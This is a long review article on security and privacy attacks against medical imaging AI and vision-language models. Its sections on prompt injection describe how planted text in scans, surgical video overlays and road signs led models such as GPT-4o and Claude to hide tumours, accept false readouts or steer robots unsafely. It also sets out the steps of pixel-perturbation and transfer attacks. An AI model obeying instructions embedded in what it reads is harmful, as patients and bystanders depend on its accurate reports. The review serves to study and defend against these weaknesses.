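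*An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Segmentation Techniques to Model Inversion Attacks* points out that even a blurry version of a scan may be enough to identify a patient if it shows a rare tumour or if face-recognition software can use it. The risk from face recognition is higher for a head scan than for a knee scan because a head scan includes the surface of the face. The experiments on gradients and generators were laboratory demonstrations that recovered images but did not go on to name a patient.

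### Copying a model through its answers

Model theft harms the company that built the model rather than the patients. The attacker sends his own images to the service and uses its answers as labels to train a "thief" model. He needs neither the weights nor the original training data. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, tested this against classifiers for gallbladder cancer and COVID-19 with a limited number of queries. To save queries, their method also trains the thief on images that are never sent to the service. They report that the method works on both classifiers.

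In one test in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), however, an attack using images unlike the original training data produced a clone that was 34.7% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the original model. The survey describes this as a meaningful recovery of the model's behaviour, but a clone that is wrong about two times in three could not replace a diagnostic product. It may still help an attacker build adversarial examples that also fool the original.

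### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Any result of training can be at most e^ε times as likely with the record as without it, apart from a small allowance for failure called δ. This ε, called the privacy budget, is unrelated to the ε that limits pixel changes. A smaller budget means stronger privacy. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10.

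The usual training method, DP-SGD, calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each image, shortens ("clips") it if it is longer than a limit C, and adds random noise n to the sum:

g = (1/L) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σ · C · n ].

L is the expected number of images in the batch, and σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose C and σ are both 1 and the network has a million weights. One image contributes a gradient of length at most 1, while the noise has a length of about √1,000,000, or 1,000. Anyone trying to reconstruct that image finds almost only noise. But if the gradients from thousands of images point in the same direction, their sum stands out from the noise, so the model can still learn what pneumonia looks like. The method therefore works best with large datasets, which many hospitals lack.

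The warfarin study provides the clearest measurement of how privacy protection can harm patients. Privacy budgets of ε = 1 or less stopped the attack from inferring patients' genes. In simulated clinical trials, however, models with budgets of 5 or less raised the risk of death or other harm to as much as 1.26 times that of ordinary fixed dosing. Budgets above 5 gave useful doses but did not hide the genes, so Fredrikson and colleagues found no setting that did both. The models were simple ones from 2014.

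Reports on medical images are more favourable. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) cites work on tissue slides in which private federated training stayed competitive, with some loss of performance, and the radiology review describes the loss as minor for outlining structures on CT. Before accepting such a loss, a hospital would need to know how many more diagnoses its own model would miss.

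Imaging studies may lose less performance partly because they accept weaker guarantees. According to *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), they commonly treat any privacy budget below 10 as private. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, so a particular attack may fall well short of it, but the attack in the warfarin study exposed patients' genes at such budgets.

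The guarantee also usually applies to each image, not each patient. The main collection in that study has 110,525 X-rays from 67,205 people. For a patient with three X-rays, a privacy budget of 8 per image guarantees only a budget of 24 for the patient. The noise also doesn't protect patients whose scans trained an earlier version of the model. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), one of the starting models was trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays without any privacy guarantee, and the later private training covered only the new hospital's images.

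## Attacks on models that read both images and text

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so a doctor can show it a scan and ask for a description or a draft report. An ordinary diagnostic classifier only returns a score or picks a label from a fixed list. General-purpose chatbots such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are vision-language models. They can also read words in an image, so an attacker can mislead them by writing a sentence in it.

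### How words in a picture can act as instructions

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of robots misled by written signs, give the common design of these models as

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) ).

The vision encoder f_v turns the image I into vectors, and f_t turns the words of the user's prompt p into vectors in the same space. The language model f_l combines the two and writes the answer y.

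In many models, the image and text vectors form one sequence. Training may teach the model to treat the prompt as a command and the image as something to describe, but the design doesn't enforce this distinction. If a scan has a sentence in its margin, the image encoder's vectors can carry the sentence's meaning, and the language model may respond as if the user had typed it.

A model that ignored all text in images would avoid the problem but lose useful information, because scans often include left and right markers, dates and measurements.

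Attackers can exploit this design with or without readable words.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Why the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded instruction | A sentence that tells the model what to report | The model obeys it |
| False label | A statement that looks like a finding or a device's readout | The model accepts it as evidence |
| Pixel perturbation | A computed change without readable words | The encoder produces misleading vectors |

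Many papers use "prompt injection" for both false labels and embedded instructions. Strictly, the term applies only to embedded instructions, because a false label contains no instruction for the model to follow.

### Instructions hidden in cancer images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an added instruction could make four chatbots leave a tumour out of their description of a medical image. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, with three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. The researchers put the instruction in the written prompt, in the image itself or in another image sent just before it. A physician then checked whether each answer mentioned the tumour.

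| Model | Tumours missed without attack | Tumours missed with attack | Share of detected tumours that the attack hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the miss rate with the attack minus the miss rate without it. By this measure, GPT-4o (67%) looks more vulnerable than Reka Core (51%). The last column of the table shows that difference divided by the share of tumours the model found without an attack, which is 86% for both models. This calculation assumes that any tumour missed without the attack is also missed with it.

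The paper counts 594 attacks, although the numbers reported with the four miss rates add up to 509. Either way, the attacks used the same 18 images, so the results are better evidence of how consistently the models failed on these images than of how they would do on other patients. Every image showed a tumour, so the study could not test whether an instruction can make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

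Some of the instructions were in dark grey on a nearly black background. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed these about as often as plainly visible ones. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69% with visible text to 14% with faint text, which is below its miss rate without any attack, so it probably did not read the faint text. A model that reads small or faint text well may therefore be easier to attack without people noticing. The paper describes the faint instructions as not obvious to human observers but reports no test of whether people notice them.

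The researchers also tested ways to protect the models, with 54 attack scenarios for each model. They added a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards, had a second copy of the model check the image and the first answer for malicious content, or did both. None of this helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut the number of successful attacks from 35 (64.8%) to 15 (27.8%). The checking model received the same image with the instruction still in it, which may explain why the second check helped so little.

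Such an attack requires access to the image or the prompt before the model processes it. Anyone who can alter the image file could forge the scan instead, but writing a sentence requires no training data and almost no skill. As with a perturbation, a radiologist who looks at the scan can still see the tumour.

### False readouts in surgical video

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, used false labels instead of commands. They collected 100 short video clips, most from keyhole surgery and the rest from colonoscopies. They tested four models on eight tasks, such as detecting bleeding, polyps or a needle left in the abdomen. The attack added a small box to the corner of the picture. The box looked like the display of an automatic detection system and gave a wrong result.

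The researchers showed the box in a single frame, in the first half of the clip, or throughout the clip. In a separate test, they left the video unchanged and added a false statement to the user's question. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks.

| Model | No attack | False statement in the question | Box in first frame | Box in last frame | Box in first half | Box throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
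| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |

Most clips lasted 30 seconds at 25 frames per second, or 750 frames each. A false label in only the last frame lowered the accuracy of o4-mini-high from 65% to 39%. If the model examined only a sample of the frames, the labeled frame would have had more influence than its share of the video suggests.

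The researchers examined bleeding more closely using ten clips with visible bleeding and ten without, running each three times. The box contradicted the video in both groups. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Model | Bleeding, no box | Bleeding, box denies it | No bleeding, no box | No bleeding, box reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 73% | 20% |
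| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 70% | 3% |

Unlike the cancer study, these clips show that false text can produce false alarms as well as missed findings. The percentages are rough, though, because repeating a clip three times does not make it three independent clips. With ten clips, the 95% confidence interval around 50% runs from about 24% to 76%.

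Two less conspicuous versions of the label had mixed effects. One imitated a readout from surgical equipment, and the other used red text a fifth of the normal size. The imitation readout reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy to 50%, as the ordinary box had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered correctly 93% of the time, with two errors in 30 answers. Two errors are weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the declines were clinically relevant across all models.

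### What the models' written reasoning showed

The researchers then asked the models to assess the bleeding clips step by step, judging the colour of the fluid, whether it was flowing, where it came from and how much there was before giving a verdict. Without the box, both Gemini models got every step right. The box affected judgements of colour least. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy ranged from 73% to 90% on the individual steps and was 77% on the verdict, while o4-mini-high's accuracy fell to 37% on flow, 33% on quantity and 37% on the verdict.

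Zhang and colleagues conclude that the false label disrupts how the models perceive the scene, not just their final answer. Errors do appear in the written steps before the verdict, but this does not establish what happened inside the model. A vision-language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the image, the question and everything written so far. If the label has already led the model to the conclusion "no bleeding", the model could describe the fluid as still to match, and its written steps would look the same as if it had misperceived the flow. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal calculations to tell these two cases apart.

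Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably protect the models either. With it, the share of correct verdicts under attack rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL but fell from 50% to 37% for o4-mini-high. The models also received worked examples in the reasoning test, so reasoning alone may not explain the whole difference.

The cancer study used models from 2024, and the surgical study used models from 2024 and 2025. Their developers have since released newer ones, so these percentages do not describe current products. The two Gemini models allow a limited comparison between generations. With the text box present throughout the video, the older model fell to 22%. The newer one did clearly better but still fell 30 percentage points, to 50%. It also sometimes produced a warning that the overlay did not match the video.

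### Obeying a command or trusting a caption

The two studies measure different weaknesses. The cancer study mainly tests whether models obey instructions, because the added text told them what to write. Some answers reported no disease but added that the model had ignored the findings as instructed. Clusmann and colleagues counted these as harmless, presumably because a doctor would notice the remark. Such answers suggest that the model detected the tumour and left it out because it was told to.

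The labels in the surgical study contained no commands, so the study tests how much the models trust the labels. Some trust is reasonable, since screens in operating theatres do show readings from other devices. A person might also rely on such a label, at least when the picture was unclear. The problem is that the models often followed the label even when the picture clearly contradicted it.

Neither description fits the attacks that changed the user's own prompt. A model cannot detect this tampering, so it processes the altered prompt as the user's own request for a false report or statement of a false fact. These results are therefore poor evidence that models treat image content as commands. The miss rates in the cancer study combine these attacks with those that placed instructions in images.

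*Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that text can mislead a system even when the system does not follow it as an instruction. The study tested a program that uses two methods to classify skin photographs as cancer or non-cancer. First, a retrieval tool finds the five most similar images in a reference collection and adopts their majority diagnosis. A vision-language model then gives its own answer based on the photograph and the retrieved images. The retrieval tool uses BiomedCLIP, an encoder that only turns images into vectors and cannot follow instructions.

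The researchers wrote a faint false diagnosis on the lesion and measured how the image's vector changed. If the encoder registers the meaning of the words, the vector should move towards the vector of the same diagnosis in text. They calculated

capture = cos(Δe, g(p)) − average of cos(Δe, g(c)).

Δe is the change in the image's vector, g(p) is the text vector of the false diagnosis, and g(c) is the text vector of an unrelated phrase of similar length. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. (The full formula first removes the general difference between image and text vectors.)

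The capture was 0.37 for the false diagnosis, 0.04 for neutral text of the same size, position and contrast, and 0.02 for blur and compression. The last two values were not distinguishable from zero. Blur and compression moved the vector almost as far as the false diagnosis did (0.30 compared with 0.36), but not towards the wrong diagnosis. The direction of the change mattered more than its size, as with perturbations of a classifier.

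The effect also depended on the size of the text when it reached the encoder. In the paper's example, shrinking the whole photograph left letters 2.6 pixels high, too small to read reliably, while cropping the photograph to the lesion first left them 9.1 pixels high. With cropping, the tool and the model gave the same wrong answer in 55% of cases, compared with 35% without.

Cropping hardly changed how often at least one of the program's two answers was wrong. This happened in about 77% of cases with cropping and 81% without it, including any errors the program would have made without an attack. Cropping mainly affected whether the two answers agreed. Two wrong answers always agree because there are only two possible diagnoses. A doctor who treated disagreement as a warning would have noticed 29% of the faulty cases with cropping and 57% without it.

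This October 2026 study tested two small, older models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med. None of the three experiments tested one vision-language model on the same images with a command, a false label and neutral text in turn, so they don't show how much each kind of text affects the model's answers. This matters because a model trained to disregard commands in images could still answer wrongly when an image contains a false diagnosis.

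### A perturbation that transfers to chatbots

Vision-language models are also open to the pixel perturbations that mislead ordinary classifiers. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, describe an attack called MedFocusLeak, which alters only the background of a medical image. It has five main parts:

1. A language model changes a few words in the correct findings to produce a plausible but false version.
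2. The program draws the false text on a blank image and adjusts the result to create a target picture.
3. Software outlines the medically important region, and the program chooses ten square areas outside it.
4. The program alters the pixels in those squares until the image's vectors resemble those of the target picture.
5. It also adjusts the pixels to draw the model's attention away from the important region.

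The program computes the perturbation on four public encoders and relies on transfer to the chatbot. For the fifth part, it minimises

log(A_region) − log(A_background),

where the two terms stand for the attention given to the important region and to the altered background. If the region receives 80% of this attention and the background 20%, the value is 1.39. If the shares change to 40% and 60%, it falls to −0.41.

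The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound images and skin photographs. Its average score for each type of image ranged from 0.46 to 0.51 on GPT-5 and from 0.43 to 0.52 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT-5 range excludes ultrasound, for which the paper labels the scores "predicted" without explanation. The best earlier attacks scored between 0.37 and 0.43 on GPT-5 for the same types of image.

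Another AI model compared the answers before and after the attack and rated the change from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half the diagnoses were wrong. Its instructions assign 0.4 to 0.6 to a partial or ambiguous change, and 0.2 to 0.3 to an answer whose medical meaning has not changed. An attack with no effect could therefore score well above zero. The averages show that the answers shifted, but they don't measure how many patients would have received a wrong diagnosis.

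A separate test on 100 chest X-rays did count wrong labels, and the attack succeeded in over 90% of cases against the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision. The paper does not report the model's error rate without an attack.

In a reader test by Ghosh and colleagues, three medical interns gave the altered images an average quality rating of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means noticeable changes and 5 means no visible difference from the original. This contradicts the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible. The attack could change a pixel's brightness by up to 16 steps out of 255, about three times the limit in the 2018 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues. With a limit of four steps, the score on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.48 to 0.33, not far above the level for an answer with the same meaning. Apparently, an attack on this chatbot could not be both strong and well hidden.

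The paper also suggests that models trained to reason are more robust, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1, a small medical reasoning model, received lower scores than several others. The models tested differ in many other ways, including how closely their encoders resemble those used to build the attack, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

The most recent models in these experiments, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were released in 2025.

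### Written signs that redirect robots and vehicles

Some experimental robots and driving programs use a vision-language model to choose their next action. An attacker can try to influence that choice with a sign the model can read. In earlier experiments, altered road signs instead made a detector misread what the sign meant. Burbano and colleagues tested the newer attack on three simulated tasks and a small robot car. In the simulations, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a driving program called DriveLM had to decide what to do at a crossing with pedestrians, and a drone had to find a particular police car.

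The CHAI attack searches for a short text and colours that work in many views of a scene. A language model proposes phrases and receives the results of each attempt, and an optimiser then chooses the best combination of phrase and colours. The attack is black-box, but it assumes the attacker knows the standing instructions the developer gave the robot's model, which a real attacker might not.

The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted. The simulated results come from images that the optimiser had not used.

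| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of cases even without a sign, so the sign accounts for only about 18 of the 51 percentage points recorded with one. GPT-4o was much more vulnerable, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better text recognition. This explanation fits the cancer study's result for faint text.

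In the robot car test, another small vehicle blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop. The researchers printed the signs and varied their lighting and positions. They apparently ran the models on photographs from the car's camera, so the percentages count driving commands rather than collisions. They also let the model's choice control the drone in a simulated flight. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with one.

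A sign's success depends on its colours as well as its wording. In one example, a sign failed to make the driving program continue, but the same word in different colours succeeded. In the landing task, well-chosen phrases in plain colours worked on GPT-4o in 26% of cases, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples, so people nearby may not understand a sign that works on the model.

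The signs include both kinds of misleading text. Those in the driving task were commands, the one on the roof made a false claim about safety, and the one on the decoy car gave it a false identity. A model may not distinguish commands from claims. In one case with the robot car, GPT-4o's output included a warning that the car could collide with something if it moved forward, but still recommended moving because the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward". If that explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, the model treated a command as evidence about the road.

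These are laboratory demonstrations on research systems, not production cars. A developer could in principle train a diagnostic model to ignore every command in an image, because a medical scan has no legitimate need to contain commands for the software that reads it. But a vehicle has to follow some written instructions from strangers, such as a road worker's sign. Burbano and colleagues therefore argue that filtering out text is not enough, and that the model must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task.

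## Why these systems are exposed, and how likely attacks are

Offenders have repeatedly defeated face checks for money, whereas the evidence on medical scans comes from laboratories and an authorised test in one hospital. Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2018 that hospitals should expect attacks on diagnostic models, and that medicine may be more exposed than other fields. Their argument comes down to four premises:

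1. Diagnostic models make errors when someone changes an image in ways that people miss.
2. People with bad intentions can reach the images.
3. Some of them would gain from the errors.
4. The people who review the results do not catch the errors.

All four conditions have to be true of the same attack. An injected tumour deceives the radiologist but does not depend on any weakness in the model. A faint perturbation exploits such a weakness, but anyone who looks at the image can still see the real tumour.

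### How small a change is enough

The experiment by Finlayson and colleagues supports the first premise. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues tested how small a change to an image can still cause errors. They trained the same kind of network on the same three tasks, gave the attacker full knowledge of the weights, and varied the maximum change per pixel from 0.2 to 5 brightness steps out of 255. With a limit of one step, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and to 0.4% on skin photographs. On chest X-rays, even a limit of 0.3 of a step reduced accuracy from 94% to 0.6%. Rounding would probably erase a change that small in an ordinary 8-bit file, although many DICOM files store finer gradations.

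Ma and colleagues exaggerate the difference when they conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, which they say often require changes of more than eight brightness steps. That figure comes from targeted attacks, which had to produce one particular label, while their own attacks were untargeted and could cause any wrong answer. Their results also show that untargeted attacks get easier as the number of classes grows. With changes limited to 0.3 of a brightness step, FGSM turned 83% of the correct readings wrong for a chest X-ray model with two classes, 89% with three and 96% with four. A photograph classifier with a thousand classes might therefore also give a wrong answer after a change far smaller than eight steps.

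The paper proposes two causes. Some medical images have fine texture all over, so the loss responds strongly to small changes across a large part of the picture. Ma and colleagues consider this only a partial explanation, because photographs can be just as intricate. They put more weight on network size. Engineers designed ResNet-50 to sort photographs into a thousand categories, but a yes-or-no diagnosis needs much simpler patterns. In their account, when a network has far more capacity than its task requires, its loss rises steeply as soon as the pixels change. Plots of the loss around example images fit this account, since the loss changes steeply around medical images and stays nearly flat around photographs. But the researchers didn't train smaller networks on the same scans, which would have tested the explanation directly.

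They also found that software can easily spot the altered images. One of their detectors measures how close an image lies to training images of the class that the network has assigned to it:

K(x) = average of exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²) over those training images x′.

Here z(x) is a list of numbers that the network computes for image x in one of its last layers, and σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) With σ = 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.78, and one at a distance of 3 contributes 0.0001. An image of a real melanoma lies close to the training images of melanomas and gets a high value. The network may label an altered picture of a harmless mole "melanoma" even though it lies far from those images, and its low value then reveals the alteration.

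This detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 against four attack methods on all three tasks. On photographs, similar detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to which pixels drive the output. In a medical image, a small region such as the lesion normally drives it, and the attack shifts that influence to tissue unrelated to the diagnosis. In their photograph of a cat, the influence only shifts from the ear to the face. However, these attacks were not designed to evade a detector, and Ma and colleagues thought that attacks exploiting the diseased area might produce features that look normal.

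### Models with a common starting point

Attackers rarely have a model's weights, and without them they often have to craft an attack on another model and rely on it transferring to the target. Many medical developers make transfer easier by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs, instead of from random weights. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) studied this practice in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*.

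The researchers attacked models that read retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue. They tested two network designs and limited changes to the images to about 2.5 brightness steps. The attacker could not query the target model, so built each adversarial example on a substitute. The table gives the target's AUROC when both models had learned from the same images, averaged over two attack methods and both designs.

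| Design of the two models | Starting weights of both | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On retinal photographs, an attacker who had guessed the model's architecture and initialization but lacked its weights did as much damage as one with full knowledge. In a control test on randomly initialized models, the researchers shuffled the values of each perturbation, and the AUROC fell by no more than 0.01 at this strength, so the damage came from the pattern of the perturbation.

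The effect was the opposite on tissue slides, where models pretrained on ImageNet resisted attacks better. Pretraining had not improved the score on unaltered images there either. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that two models keep more of what they learned from ImageNet when it helps with the new task, and that this brings their decision boundaries closer together. The pattern fits all three fields, but three is a small number to infer a rule from.

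Attacks transferred less well when the substitute model was trained on different data from the target. When both models had the same design and random starting weights, training the substitute on an equally large set of images from other patients raised the target's AUROC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56 on retinal photographs and from 0.41 to 0.67 on tissue images. Halving the substitute's training data raised the retinal figure further, to 0.75. This suggests that a company with private training data is harder to attack than one that relies on public collections.

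Private data did not always help, however. The researchers also trained target models on small collections, as a single hospital might, and attacked them using substitute models trained on ten times as many images from other patients. A retinal model pretrained on ImageNet fell from 0.88 to 0.13. One that started from random weights fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but even 0.61 is too low to be of much use to a hospital.

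Bortsova and colleagues dispute the claim that medical models are easy to attack. They write that in their experiments without access to the weights, the perturbation became visible before the attack became very effective. This held for the randomly initialized models on which they tested different strengths, but the pretrained retinal models failed completely at a strength the researchers called almost imperceptible. They judged visibility by eye, comparing the original and altered images side by side, and recommended a blinded study with medical experts. The claim that medical models are easy to attack is well supported for attackers with full knowledge of the model. For other attackers, it depends on how much the target has in common with models that anyone can download.

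### Access to the images

Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* attributes the second problem to DICOM's age. DICOM was designed when hospital networks had no connection to the internet, and its designers assumed that everyone on the network could be trusted. Hospitals have since adopted cloud storage and remote consultation, which can expose DICOM servers to outsiders.

Yazdanmehr (2023), in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, counted 3,806 DICOM servers on the internet, over 73% of them in the cloud or on DSL lines. He explains that many small imaging centres lack the expertise to set up a complex network. Trend Micro's TrendAI team later counted 3,627 servers in more than 100 countries, including 1,189 in the United States, according to HIPAA Journal. The methods may have differed, but the two counts give no sign that the problem is going away. In Britain, Rapid7's *Your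 MRI is Online* (2026) identified more than 30 systems that answered DICOM requests from the public internet.

These figures count systems that can be reached from the internet. Some may block access to their records, and others may be decoys that security researchers put online to observe intruders. Rapid7 confirmed only that the systems responded and did not try to open patient records. A 2020 investigation, which Bortsova and colleagues cite, is stronger evidence of access. It found more than 45 million medical images that anyone could view without hacking tools, on over 2,000 servers in 67 countries.

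To change a diagnosis, an attacker must be able to replace a scan, not just view it, and must do so before the model or the radiologist reads it. Many of the exposed machines are archives, which may receive a scan after a doctor has already acted on it. The counts are therefore better evidence that outsiders can steal scans than that they can alter them in time to affect a diagnosis.

Two features of hospital computing would help an intruder who got that far. First, hospitals are slow to replace software. Finlayson and colleagues point out that in 2013 most American hospitals still used a 1978 edition of the international list of disease codes, although a revision had existed since 1990. Switching cost large medical centres up to $20 million each. Security updates also require changes to the same sprawling systems. Second, hospitals lack a common way to check that an image is unchanged since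 the scanner produced it. DICOM includes security features, but HIPAA Journal reports that many sites use them only partly or not at all.

People who produce the images have the easiest access. In one example from Finlayson and colleagues, an eye doctor sticks an adversarial patch on his camera lens, and a third party's software classifies every patient as diseased. Because he doesn't alter the image file, comparing it with the camera's original output reveals no tampering.

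Anyone who can alter a scan can often alter the report too, and Raff and colleagues consider the report the easier target. This is a good reason to doubt that an intruder would alter the scan to harm one patient in a hospital where doctors act on written reports. The objection is weaker when the decision depends on someone else's reading of the image. An insurer that distrusts the doctor's report might run its own model on the scan, and a false report would not change that model's output.

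### Who would gain

The motives for attack in this literature are hypothetical scenarios, and each depends on a model taking on a role that the researchers expected it to have. Finlayson and colleagues describe the first three in the table. The last builds on a remark by Bortsova and colleagues, who list blackmail and ransomware among the risks of a breach.

| Scenario | Change in the model's reading | Gain | What has to be true first |
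|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor bills for needless surgery | A harmless mole reads as melanoma | Payment for the operation | The insurer relies on a model to approve it |
| A company tests a cancer drug | Tumours read as smaller | Approval of the drug | The regulator accepts a model's measurements |
| An insurer avoids paying for eye surgery | Mild disease reads as healthy | Lower costs | Rules tie coverage to a model's diagnosis |
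| An intruder extorts a hospital | Some scans become unreliable | A ransom | The hospital cannot tell which scans are genuine |

Large sums of money are at stake in healthcare. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $272 billion for American medical fraud in 2011, and a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. A Florida dermatologist received 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. This is evidence that some people will falsify a diagnosis for money, but not that they need adversarial examples to do it, because the dermatologist used none.

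If an insurer's model began to reject a fraudster's claims, he would need a reason to perturb an image rather than use a simpler method, such as sending in a photograph of another patient's real melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could check whether a picture matches the patient's earlier ones or has appeared in another claim. A perturbed image of the patient would pass both checks because it still shows the patient's own anatomy. The scenario is coherent, but it requires an insurer that lets a model decide claims, checks identity carefully and does not have a doctor look at the picture.

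Extortion is also a weak motive for altering scans, because ordinary ransomware already makes an entire archive unusable and requires no knowledge of medicine or machine learning. Altering a few scans might frighten a hospital more, but the intruder would have to prove that the scans had been altered.

The trial scenario needs the fewest assumptions about access, because the company that benefits could also be handling the images. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the company could even release the altered scans to the public, since nobody would see the change. But some people would have an interest in checking the company's results, and anyone who measured the tumours by hand could notice that the model's figures were too small.

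### Whether anyone would notice

Specialists often disagree about what a scan shows. Finlayson and colleagues infer that an attacker could choose borderline cases, where an expert reviewing the image could not say that the model was wrong. These cases may also be easier to attack, because an image near the decision boundary needs only a small change to cross it. But choosing them limits what the attacker can achieve. A dermatologist could use them to get paid for removing many doubtful moles, whereas someone who wanted a model to miss an obvious tumour could not count on experts to disagree.

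The fourth premise therefore depends mainly on who reads the scan after the model. If a radiologist examines every image, a perturbation has little effect unless she trusts the model over her own reading.

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration permitted a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Finlayson and colleagues treated this as the first of many such products. Each one removes the person most likely to catch a perturbation, which makes an unnoticed attack more plausible than it is in an ordinary radiology department.

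### Roads and face checks by comparison

Medicine looks more exposed than driving in one respect. Radiographers position patients and set exposures in standard ways, so an altered image does not have to work at many angles and in changing light, as a sticker on a road sign does. The sticker methods that did well in laboratories mostly failed against production cars.

Driving systems are easier to reach, because anyone can get to a road sign. A supervising driver, if there is one, may have only seconds to correct a mistake. But attacking these systems offers no obvious way to profit. A saboteur can endanger people, and the protesters with traffic cones wanted to stop the cars, but neither makes money from a misread sign. A saboteur could also remove or cover the sign, which would affect human drivers too.

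Face checks satisfy three of the premises almost perfectly. The offender may own the camera, a successful check can open a bank account or, as in Shanghai, a platform for issuing tax invoices, and no clerk looks at the result. Most of the documented crime also involves face checks. The offenders did not need the first premise, model fragility, because a prepared video exploits accurate matching. This suggests that access, profit and missing review predict crime better than fragility does. Three fields are too few to prove this, but if it is right, hospitals should worry more about who relies on a model's output without checking it than about how many pixels it takes to change that output.

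### What real offenders do

Apruzzese and colleagues make the best-documented case that attackers will not bother with optimised attacks. In August 2022, they searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A keyword search misses incidents described in other words, but these counts are still tiny for a subject with thousands of research papers.

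In their phishing study, offenders instead restyled the company name on 25 of the 100 pages that seemed designed to mislead the detector, blurred a logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. Some pages combined several tricks. In 16 cases, the offenders left the company's name out. Similar tricks had worked against text-recognition software for decades.

Products are also more complicated than the models in most experiments. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence against spam at Facebook. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content with the kind of model researchers usually attack. An attacker who sends thousands of queries may fail at the first layer, and usually cannot tell which layer blocked them.

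The number of queries an attack uses is a poor measure of the effort behind it. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to modify ten phishing pages so that they evaded seven detectors. The winning team of two used 320 queries but finished on the last of the 42 days. A single contestant in third place used 608 queries and finished on day 12. An attack that uses few queries in a research paper may therefore have taken weeks of expert work to develop.

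Practitioners apparently see little reason to prepare. A 2022 study asked hundreds of them about countermeasures, and Apruzzese and colleagues sum up the answers as "Why do so?" The head of AI at the security company Sophos saw no point in giving this type of attack priority, because many simpler ones already get past detection.

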